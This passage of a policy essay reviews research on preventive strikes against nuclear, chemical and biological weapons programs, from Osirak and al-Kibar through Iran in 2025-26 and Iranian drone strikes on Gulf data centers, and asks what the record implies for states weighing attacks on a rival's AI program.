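Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation influences whether states target a nuclear program. This is hard to reconcile with individual cases, since American officials worried about the military consequences of attacking China and North Korea, and Indian officials worried about condemnation.

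Ludvik (2019), in *Closing the Window of Vulnerability*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. Ludvik examined all the historical strikes on another state's nuclear installations and found none in which the target had threatened to retaliate with conventional (non-nuclear) forces. Ludvik then studied two cases in which a strike seemed most likely but did not happen, and found direct evidence that such a threat had restrained the would-be attacker.

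The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. A president who orders plans for an air strike but drops them because the target could shell an allied capital has seriously considered attacking. If a statistical analysis groups that decision with actual attacks, fear of retaliation will seem to have made no difference, even though it prevented the strike. Such fear may strongly deter governments from attacking even if it does little to deter them from making plans.

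Ludvik concludes that a threat of conventional retaliation is enough to deter a preventive strike. Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 counts against this. Iran had threatened retaliation for years and had twice fired large numbers of missiles at Israel in 2024, yet Israel attacked. The threat of retaliation could still deter an attacker that doubts it could withstand the response. Israel had some reason to think it could withstand Iran's, because it had shot down most of what Iran fired in April 2024 and had damaged Iran's air defenses that October.

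### Do leaders' beliefs matter more?

Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, argues that individual leaders' beliefs explain when states choose preventive force. Her 2017 article on the same subject, which Volpe reviewed, distinguishes deciding to consider force from deciding to use it. She defines a leader as considering force when they assign part of the national security apparatus to work on it and request studies of whether an attack is practical.

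On her account, leaders will leave force out of consideration only if they believe two things. The first is that the spread of nuclear weapons generally makes war less likely, because everyone fears a nuclear war. The second is that this particular rival can be deterred once it has the bomb. Leaders who see the rival as expansionist and reckless will study military options even if they don't much fear nuclear weapons in general.

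Whitlark's main evidence is the contrast between Kennedy, who studied an attack on China's nuclear program, and Johnson, who did not. They faced the same program within months of each other, so changes in the balance of power cannot easily explain the difference. Kennedy had long feared the spread of nuclear weapons and doubted that anyone could deter Mao Zedong. Johnson had more faith in nuclear deterrence. Whitlark also lists four other presidents who did not consider force against a clear nuclear threat: Harry Truman over the Soviet Union, Carter over Pakistan, George H. W. Bush over North Korea and George W. Bush over Syria.

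Volpe finds the comparison persuasive but incomplete. Johnson didn't need to request studies of an attack because he already had Kennedy's. After the Chinese test, Johnson appointed the Gilpatric Committee to advise on the spread of nuclear weapons, and its options included destroying China's nuclear capability by force. Whitlark doesn't count this as considering force because the committee's members came from outside government. Volpe also doubts that optimism is common enough to explain why preventive strikes are rare. George H. W. Bush's administration included well-known pessimists such as Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, yet senior officials excluded force as an option against North Korea because even discussing it might have endangered their diplomacy.

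The Syrian reactor is an even harder case for Whitlark. George W. Bush had invaded Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction, so he took their spread seriously. His memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, shows that he considered attacking the reactor at al-Kibar. He judged that the air force could destroy it easily, but decided against an attack because bombing a country without warning or a public justification would cause a severe backlash. Israel's leaders chose to destroy it. The difference in threat seems the better explanation, because Israel, unlike the United States, borders Syria and had fought it repeatedly.

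Whitlark's argument is still useful for thinking about AI. Leaders in the 1960s could draw on nearly two decades of experience with nuclear weapons, but nobody has experience of a rival with superintelligence, so a leader's prior beliefs would influence the decision even more. A new president or party leader could consider attacking a program that the state had tolerated for years.

### Do states simply attack when they can?

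Practicality is a simpler explanation. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main chokepoint, so Israel could delay either program by destroying a single site. Writing when an attack on Iran was still hypothetical, Fuhrmann named six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 53% chance of destroying all six. Even if it succeeded, the program could survive at an undiscovered site.

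However, a single chokepoint doesn't guarantee an attack. Bush decided against striking al-Kibar even though he had no doubt that the US Air Force could destroy it, and India spared Kahuta even though its attack plans centered on that one plant. Fuhrmann also notes that many of the measures of likely success and cost had no statistically significant effect. Practicality may therefore determine which threatened governments can act, but it may not explain why they feel threatened.

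The balance of power affects both an attack's chance of success and the consequences of failure. *Unfair fights* examines rivals' pursuit of nuclear weapons and finds that the risk of conflict is greatest when a dominant power faces a state that is rising but still weak, because the dominant power can be confident of winning with few losses. This contradicts the common belief that war is most likely when a rising state is about to overtake a stronger one. It also makes an American or Chinese attack on the other's AI program look less likely than the strikes on nuclear programs in Iraq and Syria might suggest. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and distrust each other deeply, but neither could expect to win with few losses.

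Attackers also have to decide when to strike. Sobek, Foster and Robison studied militarized conflict in general, not only strikes on nuclear sites, and found that the risk of conflict grows as a state gets closer to the bomb. This fits Bas and Coe's model, in which a state watching a rival's program waits to attack until the program seems about to succeed. But Israel bombed Osirak and al-Kibar before either reactor was operating, and neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of building a weapon. One explanation is that bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material, so Israel's last good opportunity to strike came before the reactors started up, well before either country could have built a weapon.

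Iran is a useful test because Fuhrmann and Kreps made their forecast in advance. In 2012 they thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, since Israel and Iran had never fought an open war and Iran's program had many sites, perhaps including secret ones. Nobody attacked the program until Israel did in 2025, after the two countries had exchanged direct strikes for the first time. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's argument about past conflict, although the earlier fighting had also weakened Iran's defenses and made an attack more practical. Iran's many sites did not prevent the attack, so a rival cannot count on dispersal alone to protect an AI program.

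### How much can so few cases show?

Israel began all three clear peacetime strikes in the table: Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. It is a small country, close to hostile neighbors, and its leaders have often compared a rival's bomb to a second Holocaust. Prime Minister Menachem Begin made that comparison publicly soon after the 1981 raid he ordered on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Because Israel began all three strikes, nobody can tell how much they reveal about states in general and how much about Israel. The larger powers with the most advanced AI programs have mostly refrained from such strikes in peacetime, although the United States joined Israel's 2025 war on Iran within days.

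The wartime cases enlarge the sample but make the finding about past conflict harder to interpret. States at war bomb many kinds of valuable sites, and they have already fought each other. Iraq's raids on Bushehr were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, so they might have happened even if nobody had suspected Iran of wanting a bomb. Some attacks on nuclear sites, such as Russia's occupation of Ukrainian nuclear facilities, have nothing to do with stopping a weapons program. That occupation was one of the events that prompted *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (Dolzikova 2025). Anyone who compiles a similar list for AI will have to decide whether to include Ukraine's 2026 strikes on Russian data centers.

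Cases of restraint are even harder to count, because governments keep their plans secret and often don't release the records for decades. Researchers know much about Kennedy's options because the United States later declassified many of the papers. Comparable plans in Moscow or Beijing may never become public, so the list probably includes too many American cases and too few from closed governments. The list could also include bluffs. Fuhrmann lists the Soviet Union among the states that seriously considered attacking nuclear-armed China in 1969, whereas Perkovich (2026) interprets the Soviet nuclear alert that year as more likely an attempt to pressure Beijing.

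The number of cases also depends on what counts as considering an attack. By Whitlark's standard, Johnson did not consider attacking China. He might have by Fuhrmann and Kreps's standard, which requires only that a senior official argued for a strike in private. They also count the Soviet Union as having considered an attack on South Africa because it asked for American help, whether or not it had a workable plan.

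The hardest cases to find are programs that states never began because they expected an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty governments want the bomb. Ten give up the idea for fear of being bombed, ten go ahead, and rivals strike two of those. An attack or the fear of one has then affected twelve of the twenty governments. A historian who sees only the ten programs that went ahead might conclude that force affected just two of them. Those ten are also an unusual group, because their governments either expected to escape attack or were willing to risk it.

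Fear of attack can also change how a state develops nuclear weapons. Volpe notes that China and the Soviet Union rushed toward a nuclear test, while many later states assembled the parts of a weapons capability gradually, in ways meant to lower the risk of a strike. A government that wanted advanced AI could similarly build large data centers for ordinary commercial use and delay the training run that would alarm its rivals until it could finish the run quickly.

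## Did the attacks stop the programs?

Attacks on nuclear programs have usually delayed them a little and seldom ended them. In 2011 Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They included only attacks that a state had approved in order to delay another country's bomb, and asked whether each one did. The answer always involves some guesswork, because historians can establish when a program succeeded or stopped after an attack but have to estimate when it would have succeeded without the attack.

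The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target state's program. The wartime attacks were less effective, often missing their targets because the operation failed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The finding that peacetime attacks worked better depends on how one judges just two raids, on Osirak and al-Kibar.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also note that the attacks that delayed a program came well before it posed an imminent threat, when an attack is hardest to defend in law and likely to draw the most condemnation. A government that waits for proof may therefore wait until a strike would achieve little. The case for waiting depends on a later strike working nearly as well, and the nuclear record suggests that it often would not.

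### Osirak, 1981

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which has a larger share of the isotope that can sustain an explosion than natural uranium does. In 1975, France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first actual step toward an Arab atomic weapon. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it started operating.

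Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, claimed more carefully that the delay only had to last until 1991. Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States that year, and the sanctions and inspections that followed prevented it from building one.

Both claims assume that the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb fairly soon. Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. In 2005 he collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and they differ by a factor of 25. The last column of the table divides 5 kg, which he says is the minimum for a very advanced bomb, by each estimate.

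| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Intelligence Agency | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

All these estimates assume that nobody would have noticed Iraq diverting plutonium. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and IAEA inspectors would have come as often as every two weeks. By Reiter's account, diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool and would have used more fuel than research did. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped supplying it. It also wanted to switch Iraq to a less enriched fuel that was poorly suited to making plutonium.

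This part of Reiter's argument relies heavily on France. When Iraq refused the safer fuel in the late 1970s, France gave way, largely because that fuel was not yet on the market. In 1980 it delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93%. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who helped buy the reactor and later defected, told CNN (2003) that the French laughed when they heard Iraq had only three nuclear physicists to use it, and sold it anyway. Israel had some reason to doubt that such a supplier would cut Iraq off. But France declined to rebuild the reactor after the raid, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for it.

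Reiter also argues that the raid made Saddam more determined. In September 1981 Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice. Inspectors could keep confirming that the reactor was in ruins while Iraq expanded a separate uranium program hidden from them.

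By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. He cites Jafar's memoir and the same CNN interview, a talk-show appearance six weeks before the US invasion of Iraq in which Hamza also argued for removing Saddam by force. Hamza gave no dates for the figures, and he seems to have meant the $10 billion as a total investment, not a yearly budget. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and another defector, called Hamza a "professional liar," and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi*, put the later staff at 5,000. Several sources support a large expansion, but the exact figures are doubtful.

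Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. She found that the raid triggered a new covert weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Saddam had wanted a bomb before the raid, and by Hamza's account he ordered his scientists in 1979 to build one. Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq's efforts at that stage as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). In her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq intended to use the reactor to gain experience it would need if it later acquired a better, uninspected one.

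Tamsett defends the raid largely by arguing that it forced Iraq onto a more difficult route to a bomb. Without a reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, and it ran into supply and engineering problems that it had not solved by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq was making progress on them. In August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that it would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year by 1997. Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing a bomb, and Reiter points out that the unsolved design problems would have delayed a plutonium weapon too. If he is right, Iraq would not have had a bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

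Israel destroyed a slow source of plutonium that inspectors could watch, and Iraq replaced it with a larger program hidden from them. In *Osirak Revisited*, Lewis (2005) checked Reiter's footnotes, agreed with him, and added that he would rather face a reactor under inspection than a hidden enrichment program. The hidden program was probably only a few years from a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted it, and Israel could not have counted on that war in 1981.

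It is less certain that the raid caused the expansion. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and Reiter notes that the Iranian revolution had already increased Iraq's interest in the bomb. Saddam might have built up a secret program even without the raid, though Reiter thinks he would probably have done so later.

### Norway, Iraq in 1991, and al-Kibar

The Allied raids in Norway targeted a real chokepoint. German scientists had chosen heavy water, a rare form of water, to control the reaction in their experimental reactor, and a single Norwegian plant supplied it. A British glider mission failed disastrously in November 1942. Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment three months later, but the plant was producing again within months. American bombers hit it in November 1943, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany. Cutting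 off the supply took repeated attacks over 15 months. The attacks probably had little effect on Germany's bomb effort, since the German army had already concluded in 1942 that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war.

In Iraq in 1991, the United States had overwhelming air power but poor information. American planners began the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty. Reiter rates these strikes as much less successful than the Osirak raid. Iraq's defeat ended the program by allowing inspectors to search the country, question its scientists and destroy what they found. Such inspections are a much more demanding form of coercion than an air strike, and the United States and its allies could impose them only because they had won the war.

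Israel's 2007 strike on al-Kibar looks like the clearest success. Syria cleared away the ruins and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. According to Belfer Center analysis, a state with only the beginnings of a nuclear program may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and it may have trouble finding another supplier of sensitive technology. This fits Syria, which had built its reactor with North Korean help and had little else to rebuild from. But the case is weaker evidence than it seems, because civil war broke out in Syria in 2011 and nobody can tell whether a stable government would have tried again.

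### Sabotage and the killing of scientists

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the plant's monitoring systems displayed normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, and the plant's total output continued to rise. American officials reportedly estimated that sabotage had delayed the program by 18 months to two years, but outside analysts who followed Iran's production were more skeptical. Stuxnet did not start a war, which for the attackers was a large advantage over bombing, but Iran kept its factories and engineers and now had good reason to look for further sabotage.

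States have also targeted rivals' scientists. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025) summarizes two political scientists' collection of nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programs. Ten people working on Iran's program died in such attacks between 2007 and early 2025, and Israel is believed to have killed at least 14 more when it attacked Iran in June 2025.

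The two researchers doubt that the killings work. They accept that losing experts may delay a program, but Iran may have thousands more, and the public may see the dead as martyrs and become more willing to support a bomb. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, one of the men Israel killed in 2025, had survived a car bomb in 2010 and then led Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Killings probably do the most damage when a few people know things that nobody else does. That is more likely early in a program, and by 2025 Iran had been enriching uranium for almost two decades.

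### Iran since June 2025

Iran had the largest nuclear program on this list, and the one inspectors knew best. Before June 2025 the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. On June 12 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. They never went because Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Over 12 days Israel, joined later by the United States, destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. A headline in the White House's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) called any other view fake news.

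The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign. President Donald Trump has insisted that the purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The heaviest fighting eased in April, but US forces were bombing Iran again in June (RFE/RL, *Hours After Trump Warning, US Resumes Air Strikes On Iran*), and the two sides were still exchanging fire in November.

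Reports differ on how much the second war added to the nuclear damage. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) refers to repeated strikes on the three main nuclear sites in both 2025 and 2026. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on nuclear sites after the first campaign. Both could be right if the later strikes on those sites were small. In that case, most of the damage to Iran's enrichment plants would date from June 2025.

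Iran's enriched uranium remains unaccounted for after the bombing. When inspectors last had a full picture, Iran held 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in bombs. With further enrichment, that is enough for nine or ten weapons. The agency can't verify the location or condition of this uranium and has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

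Experts believe the strikes did not destroy Iran's 60% enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimates that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordo, with the rest at Natanz. If those figures are right, Natanz holds at least 74 kg, more than enough for one bomb after further enrichment. US intelligence agencies reportedly think Iran can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. Ynet reports that most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without large vehicles.

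Iran may also have somewhere to enrich its uranium further. In November 2026 the IAEA told its member states that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, whether it was operating, or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network targeted in 2025, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location was still unknown. Most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%, so even a small surviving plant could matter a great deal.

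Inspectors have less access than they had after the first campaign. In November 2025 they were back at many of the sites that the bombing had spared (IAEA, 2025). Since the second war began, they have visited only the Bushehr power station. Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections depend on an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). The US government has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program (Scripps News, *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program*, 2026), which suggests that it does not know what survived.

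There are some signs of building work, but none proves that Iran is making a bomb. A satellite image from February 1, 2026, which The Jerusalem Post published, shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Isfahan, which could mean repair, salvage or concealment. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security described a fortified site inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz, where work began in December 2025 and has moved unusually fast. The institute thinks the site may be for missiles or other weapons but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. The Washington Institute, another US research group, had predicted that Iran would try to rebuild after a strike, perhaps in small hidden facilities in ordinary neighborhoods.

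The US government's public position has hardly changed. In early December 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said the two campaigns would guarantee that Iran never had a nuclear weapon. At the same forum, Trump said the United States might attack again "very quickly, very soon," according to Republic World's *'Iran Has Been Militarily Destroyed'*.

Officials and nuclear experts told reporters in August that the strikes had slowed the program significantly without eliminating it. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but nobody can reliably estimate the length of the delay. Iran had not clearly decided to build a bomb before June 2025, so the absence of one since then cannot be due entirely to the attacks. The attacks also led Iran to exclude the inspectors who could have measured their effect. As a result, the United States and Israel know less about the program than they did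 before the attacks, though it may now be much smaller.

### What determines the length of a delay

An attack delays a program only if it sets back the work that determines when the program finishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs two years to produce fuel for a bomb and five years to design the weapon, and that it works on both at once, so it will have a bomb in five years. If a strike adds three years to the fuel work, the fuel will still be ready when the design is, and the strike causes no delay. If the state also responds by hiring more people, who finish the fuel in four years and the design in three, it will have a bomb a year sooner than if nobody had attacked. Reiter thinks something like this may have happened in Iraq.

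An expensive facility is therefore a chokepoint only if the state has no other way to get what it produces. The reactor at al-Kibar was one, because Syria had no other known way to make the material for a bomb. Osirak was a chokepoint only for plutonium, and Iraq turned to uranium. Even a strike on a well-chosen target may leave the most useful material untouched. The 12 kg of highly enriched uranium that France had delivered in 1980 survived the Israeli raid, and after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to use it in a crash effort to build a bomb. Iran's missing stockpile poses the same problem on a much larger scale.

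Attackers also need to know about every site that matters. They apparently did at al-Kibar, but not in Iraq in 1991. An attack can also make their knowledge out of date. Iraq, Iran and North Korea all dispersed and hid their facilities after seeing the 1981 strike on Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a strike can also give other countries a false sense of security, because they see the ruins and assume the program is over.

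A state's ability to rebuild depends mostly on having people with the right skills. Foreign suppliers had provided Iraq's and Syria's reactors, and neither state could easily replace what it lost. Iran's own engineers have made its centrifuges for years. In her 2011 brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that strikes would discourage states with small programs, have mixed effects on those in the middle, and might speed up the programs of states that, like Iran, had mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel. She called this a plausible hypothesis, and with so few cases it remains one. It fits Syria and Iraq, but it is not yet clear whether it fits Iran.

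Some of the conditions that made strikes work also apply to an advanced AI program, mainly early in its life. A state that cannot make advanced chips may need years to replace them, much as Syria would have needed a new supplier for its reactor, although an attacker could still pick the wrong data center. The greatest difference comes after training, when the rival can keep copies of the finished model in several cities. Iran's 60% enriched uranium was hard to destroy because it fits in small cylinders, but it could not be copied. A strike on the data center after training would limit how widely the rival could use the model and delay training of the next one, but the rival would still have the model that the attacker feared.

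## Has force been used or threatened over programs that were not nuclear?

Chemical and biological weapons programs, like AI programs, can run on ordinary civilian equipment. A factory that makes medicine can also make poison gas, and a vaccine laboratory can grow germs for weapons. Governments that suspected a rival of such work therefore had to decide what to do about sites that looked harmless and sometimes were. There seems to be no dataset of those decisions like the one Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled for nuclear sites, so the evidence comes from a few well-known cases.

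### Libya's chemical plants, 1988–96

In the fall of 1988 the Reagan administration announced that Libya was building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, in the desert southwest of Tripoli. Libya said the plant would make medicine. According to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, a history from a US nonproliferation group, the German company Imhausen-Chemie was central to building it, under the cover story of a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. The American evidence reportedly included the layout of the sewers and the thickness of the walls, which seemed designed to contain accidental explosions. Arms Control Wonk's *Tarhuna CW Facility* (2007) recounts that the United States still had great difficulty convincing its European allies.

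President Ronald Reagan publicly left open the possibility of an attack that December. In March 1990 the White House said Libya had resumed producing poison gas at the plant, and its spokesman refused to rule out a military strike, according to AP's *Libya Poison Gas Plant a Threat* (1990). The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the administration was focusing on cutting off the plant's supplies. A week later Libya announced that a fire had destroyed the plant. Satellite photos showed so little damage that many observers considered the fire a hoax. Convoys of trucks had reportedly left the plant just beforehand, and the workers had an unexpected holiday. An Italian official thought Libya had set the fire itself to avoid another American attack like the 1986 air raid on Tripoli and Benghazi.

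If he was right, Libya took the threat seriously, but it kept its chemical weapons. NTI cites some evidence that production resumed in 1996, though output had been very low since the late 1980s, either because the plant worked badly or because Libya feared an attack. In early 1990 American and German intelligence sources estimated that Libya had made about 30 tons of mustard gas. Libya later declared 23.62 tonnes, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, so the estimate was close. Reports that the plant could make 10,000 pounds of chemical agents a day were much less useful, since at that rate Libya could have made its entire declared stock in about five days. A government that judged a rival's AI program by the size of its data centers could likewise overestimate what the program had produced.

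After the United States exposed Rabta, Libya began digging tunnels into a mountain near Tarhunah, southeast of Tripoli. In February 1996 the US director of central intelligence, John Deutch, accused Libya of building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant there. Libya said the tunnels belonged to a national water project. When reporters asked Defense Secretary William Perry whether the United States would let the plant open, he answered "No." In April he told them they could consider this a warning to Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Hints It Would Bomb Libyan Weapons Facility*. Other officials said the United States would first pressure foreign suppliers and technicians.

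Some experts doubted that the United States had a conventional bomb that could destroy the tunnels. Some people took Perry's refusal to rule anything out as a hint at nuclear weapons, so he announced that he would never recommend using them against such a target. Libya called the accusation a lie but offered talks without preconditions. By December 1997, the State Department said that construction had stopped. Reports from late 1996 attributed the delays to Western governments' disruption of Libya's purchasing network, so the threat of bombing may have contributed little to the halt.

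The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency had said there was absolutely no doubt about the purpose of the Tarhunah site. Yet when Libya gave up its chemical weapons in 2003–04, it declared a production plant at Rabta but none at Tarhunah. An American diplomat involved in the disarmament said Libya had imported equipment for a second plant but never unpacked it. US intelligence may have correctly identified what Libya wanted to build but overestimated its progress, in which case bombing Tarhunah in 1996 might have hit only empty tunnels.

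It is also unclear how much threats of force contributed to Libya's decision to disarm. Hart and Kile report in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that US officials credited their own tough policy and noted that Libya approached Britain days before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. But Libya had reportedly been seeking better relations since the 1990s, and its prime minister said the programs used scarce resources for little military or political benefit. Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, complained in 2004 that no country had given him a security guarantee. In 2011, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him, which may make other governments less willing to trust such assurances.

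### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed al-Shifa, the largest pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed two US embassies in East Africa and killed 224 people. The United States said the factory was involved in making the nerve agent VX and that its owners had ties to al-Qaeda. The missiles killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to the encyclopedia entry *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*.

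The main physical evidence was a soil sample taken near the factory. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that US officials said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX, but disclosed almost nothing about how the laboratory had identified it. The officials also cited intercepted communications. According to Human Rights Watch, the US government kept this evidence secret, rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory analyze the sample. Even a correct analysis would have shown only that the chemical was in the soil, not who made it or where.

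Later testimony from Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda, supports part of the American case. The New York Review of Books describes it as partial but striking corroboration that the group was involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum, though al-Qaeda could have worked at a site in the city other than the factory. American officials later acknowledged that their evidence against the factory was less solid than they first suggested. The factory's owner sued, arguing that the government had analyzed the evidence negligently. A US court held that the president's judgment was a protected policy decision "whether inaccurate or not," according to the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America*.

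Sudan could do little to retaliate, so if the strike was a mistake, the main consequence for the United States was embarrassment. China could respond much more forcefully to a government that struck the wrong data center there.

### Syria, 2013–18

Syria's government acknowledged in July 2012 that it had chemical weapons, so the dispute was about whether it would use them. President Barack Obama warned the next month that using them, or moving large quantities of them, would cross a "red line." On August 21, 2013, a chemical attack hit suburbs of Damascus, and UN inspectors confirmed that sarin was used. Kallenborn and Zilinskas, in *Disarming Syria of Its Chemical Weapons*, put the death toll at 1,429, including 426 children, though other counts are lower. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

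Obama prepared to strike Syria but first asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. The British parliament had already voted against taking part. Russia then proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of the declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014.

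Obama's threat to bomb Syria probably removed more of its chemical weapons stockpile than bombing would have, even though he might not have been able to carry out the threat. It may have worked partly because President Bashar al-Assad could give up the chemicals and still win his civil war with other weapons. A government that saw advanced AI as the basis of its future power would find it much harder to accept a demand to give it up.

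Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attacking aircraft had used, and the base was operating again within days. A year later a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France then fired 105 missiles at a research center in Damascus and two storage sites near Homs. International inspectors had visited the research center in 2017 and seen nothing there that violated the Chemical Weapons Convention.

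These strikes were meant mainly to punish Syria for using chemical weapons and to deter it from using them again. They may have had some effect, since Syria carried out no confirmed chemical attack on that scale afterwards, but Assad was also winning the war by then and had less need for such weapons. The strikes did not uncover the rest of the program. After Assad fell in December 2024, the organization that enforces the convention said that more than 100 sites might have been involved, about four times as many as he had declared.

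### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program. It put much of the work under Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system, and a satellite photograph could not show whether a fermentation plant was making vaccines or weapons.

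In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists found this plausible, and the question remained open for more than a decade.

Western governments learned most of what they knew about the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites, where Soviet officials obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program existed and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed to further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories.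 The US State Department still believes that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program.

Neither the United States nor Britain threatened to attack the Soviet Union. Its thousands of nuclear weapons may be enough to explain why, but there were other reasons. Before 1989 the evidence was too weak to justify an attack on any country. After Pasechnik defected, the two governments were negotiating with Gorbachev over arms control and the future of Germany, and they did not want a public quarrel. Their private diplomacy got inspectors into some of the buildings but never confirmed that the work had ended.

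### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers, 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS said drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and firefighting caused water damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

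*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Some lasted more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). AP called the disruption localized and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which caused outages around the world.

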